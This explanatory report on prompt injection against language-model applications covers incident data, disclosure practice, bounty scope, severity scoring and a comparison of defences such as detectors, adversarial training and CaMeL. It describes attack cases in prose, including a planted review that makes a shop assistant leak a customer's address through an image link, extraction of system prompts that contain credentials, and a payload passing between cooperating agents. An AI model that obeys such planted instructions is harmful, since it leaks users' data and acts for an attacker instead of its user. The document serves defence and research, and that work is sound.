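OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation, ranks prompt injection first in the Top 10 risks for language-model applications it published in August. Earlier editions relied on the judgment of security practitioners. This time OWASP also used a record of incidents, and prompt injection ranked far lower on that measure. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it wouldn't have made the list on incidents alone.

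The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP didn't want a single unusual year to override the vote.

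OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Misinformation, which a model can produce without any attacker, shows the opposite pattern: practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data.

The explanation is plausible, because detectors in LLMail-Inject caught most of the emails that would otherwise have worked. But the incident count would also be low if few criminals were trying, and the web searches found few attempts at theft, which gives that alternative some support. Invicti, which sells security products, overstates the evidence when it says that low counts mean the defences are working. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

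How people record incidents may also matter. If an injected email makes an assistant leak a file, a database may list this as a disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose two companies each report one theft in a year. The first received 10,000 payloads and stopped all but one, while the second received a single payload, which worked. A public database would show one theft for each company, even though only the first was attacked heavily.

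Companies could publish how many payloads reached their applications, how many the model followed and how many had their intended effect. Those figures would let researchers test OWASP's explanation by comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones that receive similar mail. The poorly defended ones should lose data much more often if defences are preventing losses, but both groups should lose very little if attacks are rare. Researchers could also give unprotected agents mailboxes and invented secrets, let them read ordinary mail and web pages for several months, and count how many secrets leaked.

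## How findings are reported and how vendors respond

A flaw in a language-model application usually appears in a public database only after someone reports it and the vendor agrees that it is a flaw. This process is harder than with ordinary software because the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next, and because vendors disagree about which effects of an attack indicate a flaw.

### From discovery to publication

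Suppose an authorized tester plants a review that makes the kitchen shop's assistant send an invented customer's address to the tester's server. In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports this privately and delays publication so that the shop can fix it. The shop's staff try to reproduce the attack, decide whether it counts as a vulnerability, rate its severity and fix the flaw. The tester then checks the shop's fix, and one or both of them publish an account.

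A deadline keeps the vendor from leaving the flaw unaddressed indefinitely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on how language models are changing vulnerability research, gives 90 days as the common period. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days.

Such long delays make sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. By one older estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. But in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. These flaws are in ordinary code, and an injected instruction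 in plain English may be even easier for a second person to think of.

Vendors often have trouble reproducing reported problems with language models. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post on designing bounty programmes, points out that an assistant's specified behaviour is little more than to respond helpfully. A researcher who gets an unhelpful response may have found something the model has always done, and it may not happen again. If a payload works 30% of the time, a vendor's engineer who tries it three times has about a 34% chance (0.7^3) of seeing it fail every time, and may then close the report. With ten tries, that chance drops to about 3%.

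Vendors also have more of these reports to check. According to figures the same post cites from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, validated reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 210% in 2025 and prompt injection findings rose 540%. These growth rates are second-hand and come without starting numbers, so we can't tell from them how many reports a typical vendor receives.

### What a report should contain

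The vendor needs enough detail to repeat the test and to know what result to expect. The model's version and the test date matter because the vendor may have changed the model since, and in the TicketOracle experiment changing only the model turned constant success into constant failure. The tester should also record the settings, such as whether the assistant's memory was on, and whether each try began in a new conversation.

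A report on the shop assistant might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Chat assistant on the shop's website, standard settings, no saved memory |
| Model | Name and version as the shop's help page gives them |
| Dates | 3 and 4 March, with the time of each try in an attached log |
| Accounts | One reviewer and one customer, both belonging to the tester |
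| Steps | The reviewer posts on a hidden test product. The customer asks about noise and about her order. |
| Payload, by function | Remarks that match the question, an instruction to put order details in a picture's address, and a destination on the tester's server |
| Result | The reply contained the picture in 15 of 40 tries, and the address reached the server in 12 |
| Comparison | No such picture in 40 tries without the review |
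| Privilege crossed | A reviewer obtained data that only the customer's session may read |
| Proof | A unique string in an invented address, and no real customer's data |
| Proposed repair | Stop the page from loading pictures from outside sites, and remove outside links from replies |

The success rate was 12 out of 40, or 30%, but with so few tries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45% (95% confidence interval). An engineer who reads this will know not to conclude anything from three failures in a row. The gap between 15 and 12 suggests that something between the reply and the server, perhaps a browser setting, sometimes stopped the request.

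The report's entry on privilege gives the shop a reason to act. Without it, the report would only describe a strange picture in a chat window. The proposed repair also changes a step that the shop fully controls, and it is much easier to test than a request for firmer instructions to the model would be.

The shop's security team needs the full payload to repeat the test, but other readers don't. The published paper on mail agents by Wu and colleagues omits complete payloads, vendors' names and the addresses of live services.

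### Unwanted text and crossed boundaries

The main dispute is whether unwanted model output is itself a vulnerability, or counts as one only if an attacker also crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a reviewer's privileges and a customer's. Vendors mostly favour the narrower definition for their security programmes. They can fix a flaw in a boundary and test the repair, but they can't prevent every unwanted output. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI policy stating that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

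Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which are older than its programme for AI products, make a similar distinction. A security vulnerability requires a fix, but an "abuse risk" is often inherent in a useful feature, so Google would keep the feature and add protections against misuse at scale.

The argument for a broader definition is that people can be harmed even if no data is stolen. A planted review might get a shop's AI assistant to recommend a dangerous kettle. The attacker would have changed the shop's advice to customers without reading anything private or using any tools. A programme that pays only for reports of data theft gives researchers little reason to look for such attacks.

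Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their security programmes, but they treat injections differently. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google still encourages researchers to report them. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among the qualifying bugs, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The two accounts are compatible if Google pays only when an injection leads to an unauthorised action or data theft.

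Microsoft similarly defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It may also investigate harmful content, but gives it no severity rating. It doesn't consider extracting a service's system prompt (the developer's instructions) a vulnerability.

OpenAI's safety programme covers cases that fall between the two definitions. It accepts injections that hijack a victim's agent, along with other issues that OpenAI calls "outside conventional security vulnerabilities". Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher doesn't have to settle which definition applies before submitting one. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the programme as targeting design or implementation issues that lead to material harm. The invented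 shop report would still be excluded, because an attack must work at least half the time.

Under its rules on HackerOne, Anthropic's security programme covers only flaws in infrastructure and code. Researchers can report issues with the model's content and responses to a separate email address. Anthropic also runs a model safety programme that pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past its safeguards whatever the user asks.

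For an agent, the boundary can depend on what the user has agreed to check. A 2025 version of the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a "clear security boundary" that confines the agent's writing to the project's folder. It also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. A payload that got the agent to write outside the folder without permission would plainly cross the boundary. If a payload got the agent to propose a harmful command and a tired user approved it, the vendor could argue that the product had worked as designed. The researcher could reply that the user didn't know a stranger had suggested the command.

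0DIN, a bounty programme linked to Mozilla, buys reports about other companies' AI products, and its prices give a rough idea of how one buyer values these effects. It lists $100 for extracting a system prompt and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. For attacks on applications, it lists $2,500 to $7,500 for changing data without authorisation and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands.

### Leaked developer's instructions

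Vendors disagree most visibly about system prompts. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They tested every application with known extraction queries from public collections, sending each query ten times.

To check that the model hadn't invented the leaked instructions, the team asked developers to confirm the leak when it could reach them. Otherwise, it required at least seven of the ten replies to agree in meaning, then had two researchers review the logs separately. Consistent replies make invention less likely but don't rule it out. The rule also misses less reliable leaks, since a query that works half the time would pass only about 17% of the time.

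By this method, 1,064 of the applications (89%) leaked their instructions, and no platform had a rate below 81%. About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction telling the model to keep the others secret, so such an instruction can fail. These figures don't measure how often it helps, because outsiders can't see how many of the applications that didn't leak also had one.

All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, which would help a competitor copy it. Only about 2.9% included personal details of the developer, such as a home address, and 1.6%, or roughly 17 applications, exposed access credentials. One popular travel planner had a key for a commercial map service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

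All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the issue a medium-severity vulnerability, while the other four assigned no rating. When the paper appeared, the platforms had not yet told the researchers what they would change. The researchers also wrote directly to 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could access the prompts. Some removed personal information or revoked exposed keys, and the travel planner's developer cancelled the map key.

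These repairs suggest a way to settle much of the disagreement. It is hard to stop a model from revealing its instructions, but a developer can remove a key from them in minutes. If developers assume that anyone can read the prompt, as Microsoft's rule in effect requires, a leak exposes only the prompt's wording. A key in the prompt is a flaw under any definition, because it gives whoever reads it a privilege they shouldn't have.

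### Scoring severity

Once a vendor accepts a report, it has to decide how urgent the repair is. Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw that stays within one system, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

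impact = 6.42 × *I*

*V* stands for where the attacker can act from, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs and *U* for whether a user has to take part. Each of these four values is higher when the condition is easier for an attacker to meet. *I* combines the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The kettle review is hard to score because several questions have two reasonable answers. Both raters in this example agree that the attack works over the internet (*V* = 0.85) and that the loss of confidentiality is high (*I* = 0.56).

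| Question | Cautious rater | Worried rater |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | High (0.44), because most tries fail | Low (0.77), because posting a review is easy |
| Privileges | Low (0.62), because the attacker needs an account | None (0.85), because anyone can open one |
| User's part | Required (0.62), because a customer must ask a question | None (0.85), because she does nothing unusual |
| Score | 4.8, medium | 7.5, high |

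If the cautious rater also considered the loss of one address to be limited, the score would be 2.6, which is low. CVSS version 4.0 helps with one of these questions because it distinguishes a user who actively cooperates from one who only uses the product normally. But neither version accounts for the success rate, so a payload that works 5% of the time can have the same score as one that works 95% of the time. The base score also omits the number of customers who will encounter the payload.

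Microsoft's scale for AI flaws avoids most of this by rating them by outcome. An injection is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click. The kettle review would therefore be Critical if an automatically loading image sent out the stolen address, and Important if the user had to click a link to send it. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, so raters can take success rates into account, but the scale gives no rule for doing so.

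The severity rating can affect the researcher's pay as well as the vendor's schedule. An older copy of Microsoft's Copilot bounty terms lists awards of $4,000 to $30,000, depending on severity and the quality of the report. Until February 2025, a moderate-severity flaw earned nothing. According to eWeek, Microsoft now pays up to $5,000 for one, so a moderate rating costs the researcher somewhat less than it did.

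### What vendors did with the reports

The largest set of outcomes for prompt injection reports comes from the study of mail agents. Wu and colleagues contacted 67 vendors, of which four developed agent frameworks and 63 developed applications. All four framework developers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application developers did. Reports that had not received a CVE number were still under review or repair.

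The researchers left the 16 CVE numbers out of the paper because the flaws were still unfixed and attackers could have used the numbers to identify vulnerable products. This protects users from some attackers, but the owner of a mail agent cannot check whether the numbers cover their product. A vendor's acknowledgment is a poor measure of safety because it can come long before a repair.

Another report, sent to many vendors at once, had better results. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching encrypted traffic can often identify the topic of a conversation with a model from the size and timing of the packets. The attack isn't a prompt injection, and vendors can reduce the risk with ordinary code, for example by adding random amounts of padding to each packet. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded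 with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers. Their results cover 28 models from 11 hosts, so they may have counted models rather than companies, and the share of companies that fixed the problem is uncertain. They published in November 2025, after the vendors willing to fix the problem had done so but while others were still exposed.

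For comparison, Lbath and colleagues examined a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories for ordinary software. Among the cases that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so this may not be the start of a trend. Google's Chrome browser team was faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026.

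The deployed assistants described earlier had similar repair times. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks and ZombieAgent in 81 days, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about eight to fix CoSnitch. Four well-publicised cases are too few to establish a typical time, but they don't suggest that vendors of hosted assistants are generally quicker, even though these vendors can repair their own servers without waiting for customers to install anything.

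How a flaw is reported also seems to affect whether it gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws in ordinary software.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's team of researchers (2019–2021) | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| XBOW, an automated tester, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
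| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The first two programmes send selected reports, while the others send them in bulk. The programmes also differ in the age and severity of the flaws and in how much time maintainers had to respond, so the method of delivery can't explain the whole gap. But the low rates for bulk reports are a warning for researchers who automate the search for injections. A tool can produce hundreds of working payloads against one assistant that all exploit the same missing check. Grouping them into one report about that check would give the vendor far less to read.

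### Why hosted assistants often get no CVE

A company that sees a CVE entry for a program it uses can check whether it has an affected version and install the fix. Customers of a hosted assistant have no version to check and no fix to install, so for years the CVE catalogue largely left such services out. Its rules now allow entries for them, but the vendor usually decides whether a flaw in its own product gets one.

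Practice varies on whether flaws in hosted services get CVE numbers. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all have them, even though the Microsoft assistants they affect run on the company's own servers. Flaws in frameworks fit the CVE catalogue more easily because developers install frameworks and need to know when to update them. The LLMSmith study, for example, led to 13 CVE numbers.

The best argument for numbering flaws in hosted services is that fixing a flaw doesn't recover data already stolen through it. A company that used Copilot in early 2025 could search its mail for signs of EchoLeak only if it knew that the flaw had existed and when. Numbering these flaws would also make public counts more complete. OWASP drew partly on vulnerability databases when it compared the risks to language-model applications, so an injection flaw that a vendor fixed silently would be missing from that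 part of the evidence.

Opponents can point out that an entry that requires no action wastes the time of the staff who monitor the catalogue. The catalogue is also growing fast. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A vendor that lists every flaw may also look less safe than one that hides them. And it can be unclear what an entry for an injection should describe. If the vendor retrains the model so that a payload works 2% of the time instead of 30%, the flaw is smaller, but a database that lists flaws as either open or fixed has no good way to record that.

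A reasonable compromise would be to assign vulnerability numbers to missing controls rather than to the injected text that exploits them. For example, "The page loads pictures from any outside site" describes a flaw that the shop either has or has repaired, regardless of how often the model obeys instructions in a particular review. An entry would be most useful when the flaw could have exposed customers' data before the repair. Small changes in how often a model follows injected text would fit better in a system card, with the other test results.

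### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who probes someone else's system may break computer-crime law or the service's terms, even with good intentions. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. OpenAI offers one for authorised research.

Such a promise leaves several risks. Vendors write the conditions and may also judge whether a researcher met them. Anthropic, for example, reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. The promise also binds only the company that makes it. If the kitchen shop authorised a test, its model supplier could still close the tester's account for sending suspicious prompts, and a real customer whose address leaked could still complain or sue.

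Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law against computer intrusion. The policy doesn't bind companies, US states or other countries. Because it concerns security research, it may also be less help to someone who tests whether an assistant gives dangerous or biased advice, which many vendors don't regard as a security matter.

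Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose extending the practices of software security to AI flaws in general. They want a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, so that vendors can reproduce and sort reports more easily. They also call on vendors to run disclosure programmes that offer a legal safe harbour and are broad enough to cover harmful behaviour that existing security programmes exclude. A broader scope would also bring in more weak reports, and vendors would have to pay people to read them.

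They also propose shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it may affect. The kettle review might exploit a tendency of the model, a default setting in a software library and a weakness in the shop's own page, but the tester may only be able to identify the shop. A coordinating body could alert the model's supplier, the library's developers and other shops that use the same components. It could also have saved McDonald and Bar Or from sending some of their repeated messages to companies that never replied, though it couldn't have made those companies fix anything.

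## Which fixes work, and how they are tested

In the report on the kitchen shop, the tester proposed that the page stop loading external images. The shop's developers could also screen reviews for planted instructions, use a model trained to resist them, or redesign the assistant so that it can do little harm even if the model follows them. These repairs change different parts of the application, and most have drawbacks in ordinary use.

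In November 2026, He and colleagues published a comparison of several defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark of complete simulated jobs. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, averaged over five kinds of fixed payload. The last column matters because a defence can stop an attack by abandoning the user's job.

| Defence | Type | Attack success | Jobs completed, no attack | Jobs completed during an attack |
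|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 23.4% | 57.7% | 36.1% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 10.3% | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| MELON | Detector | 3.9% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 63.9% | 33.8% |
| CaMeL | Limits on the application | 1.7% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE | Training | 0.5% | 64.9% | 57.9% |

PIPETTE is He and colleagues' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The attackers in this test also never revised a payload that failed. Adaptive attackers, who know a defence and adjust to it, have defeated many published defences.

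### Closing one exit

Closing an exit, as the repairs at each sink do, blocks a route by which an attack takes effect, whatever the attack has made the model write. One long test of this approach used secrets in a developer's instructions rather than planted documents. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three invented credentials and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

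The most successful defence was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing part of the developer's instructions. Nothing got past it in any run of 500 rounds. Five defences that relied on a model, such as warnings in the prompt or a classifier for incoming messages, all suffered a critical leak between round 39 and round 277. (The paper counts 15,000 attacks in the repeat tests of the filter, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.)

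Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the defences except the output filter and ran 5,000 attacks, only 23 leaked anything, and the highest leak score was too low for a complete credential to have leaked. Several imperfect defences together may therefore be worth having.

The filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact pieces of the instructions, so they could have missed a leak in any other form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. They didn't measure how many proper replies the filter would block. If the kettle shop's returns policy were in the assistant's instructions, for instance, a filter like this could stop the assistant from quoting it to a customer.

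This kind of filter works only if the secret is known in advance. The shop has the customer's address and can look for it in outgoing links, but a mail agent can't list every private fact in a mailbox. Some channels that can leak data are also features users want. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated application is still allowed to send email, an injected instruction can put private data in a plausible message.

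### Detecting planted text

Most detectors scan outside text before it reaches the model and block whatever looks like an injection. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, describe a simple way to build one. They labelled entries from a public injection contest as malicious, added an equal number of harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles, and trained several kinds of classifier to tell the two apart.

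A detector trained to tell contest entries from Wikipedia sentences may learn the wrong distinction. The entries give orders and the Wikipedia sentences state facts, so the detector could score well just by flagging orders. Genuine reviews contain orders too, such as advice to descale a kettle before using it.

Training on equal numbers of malicious and harmless texts also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Suppose one review in 10,000 contains a payload, and a detector catches 95% of payloads but wrongly flags 1% of genuine reviews. Among a million reviews, it would catch 95 of the 100 payloads and flag about 10,000 genuine reviews. Fewer than one in 100 flagged reviews would be malicious, and the shop's staff would probably stop checking them.

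Better detectors can still be useful. WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026) says PIGuard came first in a Mozilla AI test of open-source guardrails. PIGuard cut attack success to a tenth of its original rate without reducing ordinary work, but during attacks the agent finished fewer jobs with it than with no defence. According to He and colleagues, this is because the detector discards the whole flagged document, including the information the user asked for.

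A detector can also have a good average and still be weak against one kind of attack. PromptGuard stopped every attack of two kinds, but 31% of attacks of another kind succeeded. A company that tested only the first two kinds would have thought it was safe.

MELON examines the agent's actions instead of the text. It runs the job again with the user's request masked, and if the agent still makes the same tool calls, planted text probably caused them. The extra run made jobs take between 2 and 3.5 times as long.

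### Training on more attacks

Developers usually train a model to resist injection by collecting attacks that work and retraining the model on jobs that contain them. They reward the model when it finishes the user's job without doing the attacker's. OpenAI used its automated attacker GPT-Red this way while training GPT-5.6. According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, with no measurable loss of general ability. This is the developer's own result, and a test of direct injection doesn't establish how the model would treat a planted review.

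A study by He and colleagues tested whether training a model on more working attacks makes it safer. They ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. Two of these attacks could revise their payload over about 250 attempts per task.

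The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model copies the actions it took when no payload was present. They also tried a third collection, from PIPETTE's attacker. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

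| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but two of those gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer. Only the Qwen rows compare a much larger collection with a smaller one, and each collection gave the worse result in one of them. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could easily be luck. If the two collections were equally good and each result came from a separate sample of 40 tasks, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten.

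The tasks were also atypical, because simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 of them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, therefore describes the experiment as a stress test on known weak spots. The experiment is good evidence that more working attacks don't guarantee a safer model, but weak evidence that they make it less safe.

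### Techniques and rewordings

He and colleagues think PISmith's extra attacks were mostly rewordings of a few techniques. Both PISmith and RL-Hammer encourage variety, but different wording is enough to count as variety, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new way to divert the agent.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique in each working attack, and grouped similar descriptions. Another model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the techniques collected so far explained a separate family of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in its training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Both older attackers' scores stalled, so the measure explains PIPETTE's advantage better than it explains the gap between 19 and 11. The researchers haven't checked the scores against human judgments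 and don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for finding something new:

extra reward = *r* × (1 − *E*)

Here *r* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the score for how well known techniques explain it. A working attack with an *E* of 0.2 earns 0.8, while one that rewords a known technique and has an *E* of 0.9 earns 0.1. PIPETTE's attacker found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections. Its collections also produced the safest model in every row of the table, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

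PIPETTE also has its own method of retraining. The model learns to write out two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The developers know where they put the payload, so they can also score each token the model writes:

score = log(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

A token's score is log(*p*₁/*p*₂), where *p*₁ is its probability when the model is told to ignore the payload and *p*₂ is its probability when the model is told to obey it. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. A single reward for the whole job doesn't show which step went wrong.

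This precision seems to prevent a common side effect of retraining, in which the model completes fewer ordinary jobs. Of 97 ordinary jobs, Llama completed 39 before retraining, 16 after learning by copying from PISmith's collection, and 40 after the full PIPETTE method.

The researchers then attacked three models trained with the full method, using the two attacks that revise their payloads. Of the 40 tasks, the two attacks succeeded on 0 and 1 respectively against Llama, 1 and 2 against Qwen3.6-27B, and 2 and 4 against GPT-OSS-20B. Before the training, they had succeeded on 20 and 37 against GPT-OSS-20B, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

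But the attacks came from a small model that wasn't told about PIPETTE's checks, and a stronger attacker that knew about them might do better. The practice and test tasks also shared some tools and attacker goals. Even after training, the model may still obey a payload, and outsiders can't easily find out which techniques its training didn't cover.

### A plan made before reading: CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, starts from the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a mail agent whose user wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The agent handles the request in five steps:

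1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never reads it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address in a fixed format.
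4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address gets the same tags.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a rule in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. It then allows or refuses the action.

A payload in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern had two separate models but no tags, so it was open to this substitution. In CaMeL, the tag records that the address came from an untrusted email. If the address isn't already on a trusted list, the interpreter can refuse to send the reminder or ask the user first.

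On AgentDojo, CaMeL cut attack success against Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%, while ordinary jobs completed fell from 60 to 56 out of 97. The drop in completed jobs was larger during attacks, as the first table shows. A small model may be a poor choice for this design, because the planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data.

The rules about data can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes much more than the separate plan does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. This isn't surprising, because to pay a bill an agent normally takes the amount and account number from a document someone else wrote, and a strict rule would treat both as untrusted.

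Garby and colleagues also argue that tracking data this way is easy to get wrong, and identify gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Their alternative has computer-checked proofs that its tracking works as intended. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included them.

### What a fixed plan can't do

CaMeL suits jobs whose steps are clear from the request. It can't easily handle a request to do whatever an email asks, because the planner would need to read the email. It also can't make a summary truthful.

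CaMeL also applies each rule to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. No single tool call breaks that rule, so CaMeL has no natural way to enforce it. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before it runs and has the planner repair any violation. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops to cover every possible path.

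Protected agents can lose their protection when they work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with three agents, all using CaMeL. The first read a database of invented job applicants, the second summarised the records, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. A payload in the database made the third agent also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents had treated the database text as untrusted, but the third received it inside a message from its "user", the second agent.

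The fix passes instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags attached to the data. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% when the protection also covered messages between agents. The extra protection made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models.

### Least privilege

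Developers who don't want to rebuild an application can use much simpler limits. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. The shop's assistant needs to read one customer's orders, but it doesn't need to change them, send email or fetch arbitrary web pages. The read-only database account in Pedro and colleagues' bookshop experiment was a fix of this kind.

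Removing a dangerous permission is hard when it is the reason people want the product. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the security company Forcepoint counts any agent that can send email, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly gives up some usefulness for security. The paper recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

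Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three elements of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside) within a session, unless a person approves its actions. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the security researcher Ariel Fogel calls this a helpful rule of thumb but warns that some attacks work with only two elements present. Fogel also says that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them.

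### Asking the user

The program can ask the user to confirm any action that is too useful to remove but too risky to automate. This stops an attack if the user notices something wrong. The usual objection is that people who see many requests begin to approve them by habit. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this "user fatigue", and Willison adds that even careful people have bad days, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Neither source gives a measured rate of careless approvals.

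The objection is plausible. If a mail agent asked for approval 40 times a day and one request in 5,000 were malicious, the user would see a malicious request about once every 125 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

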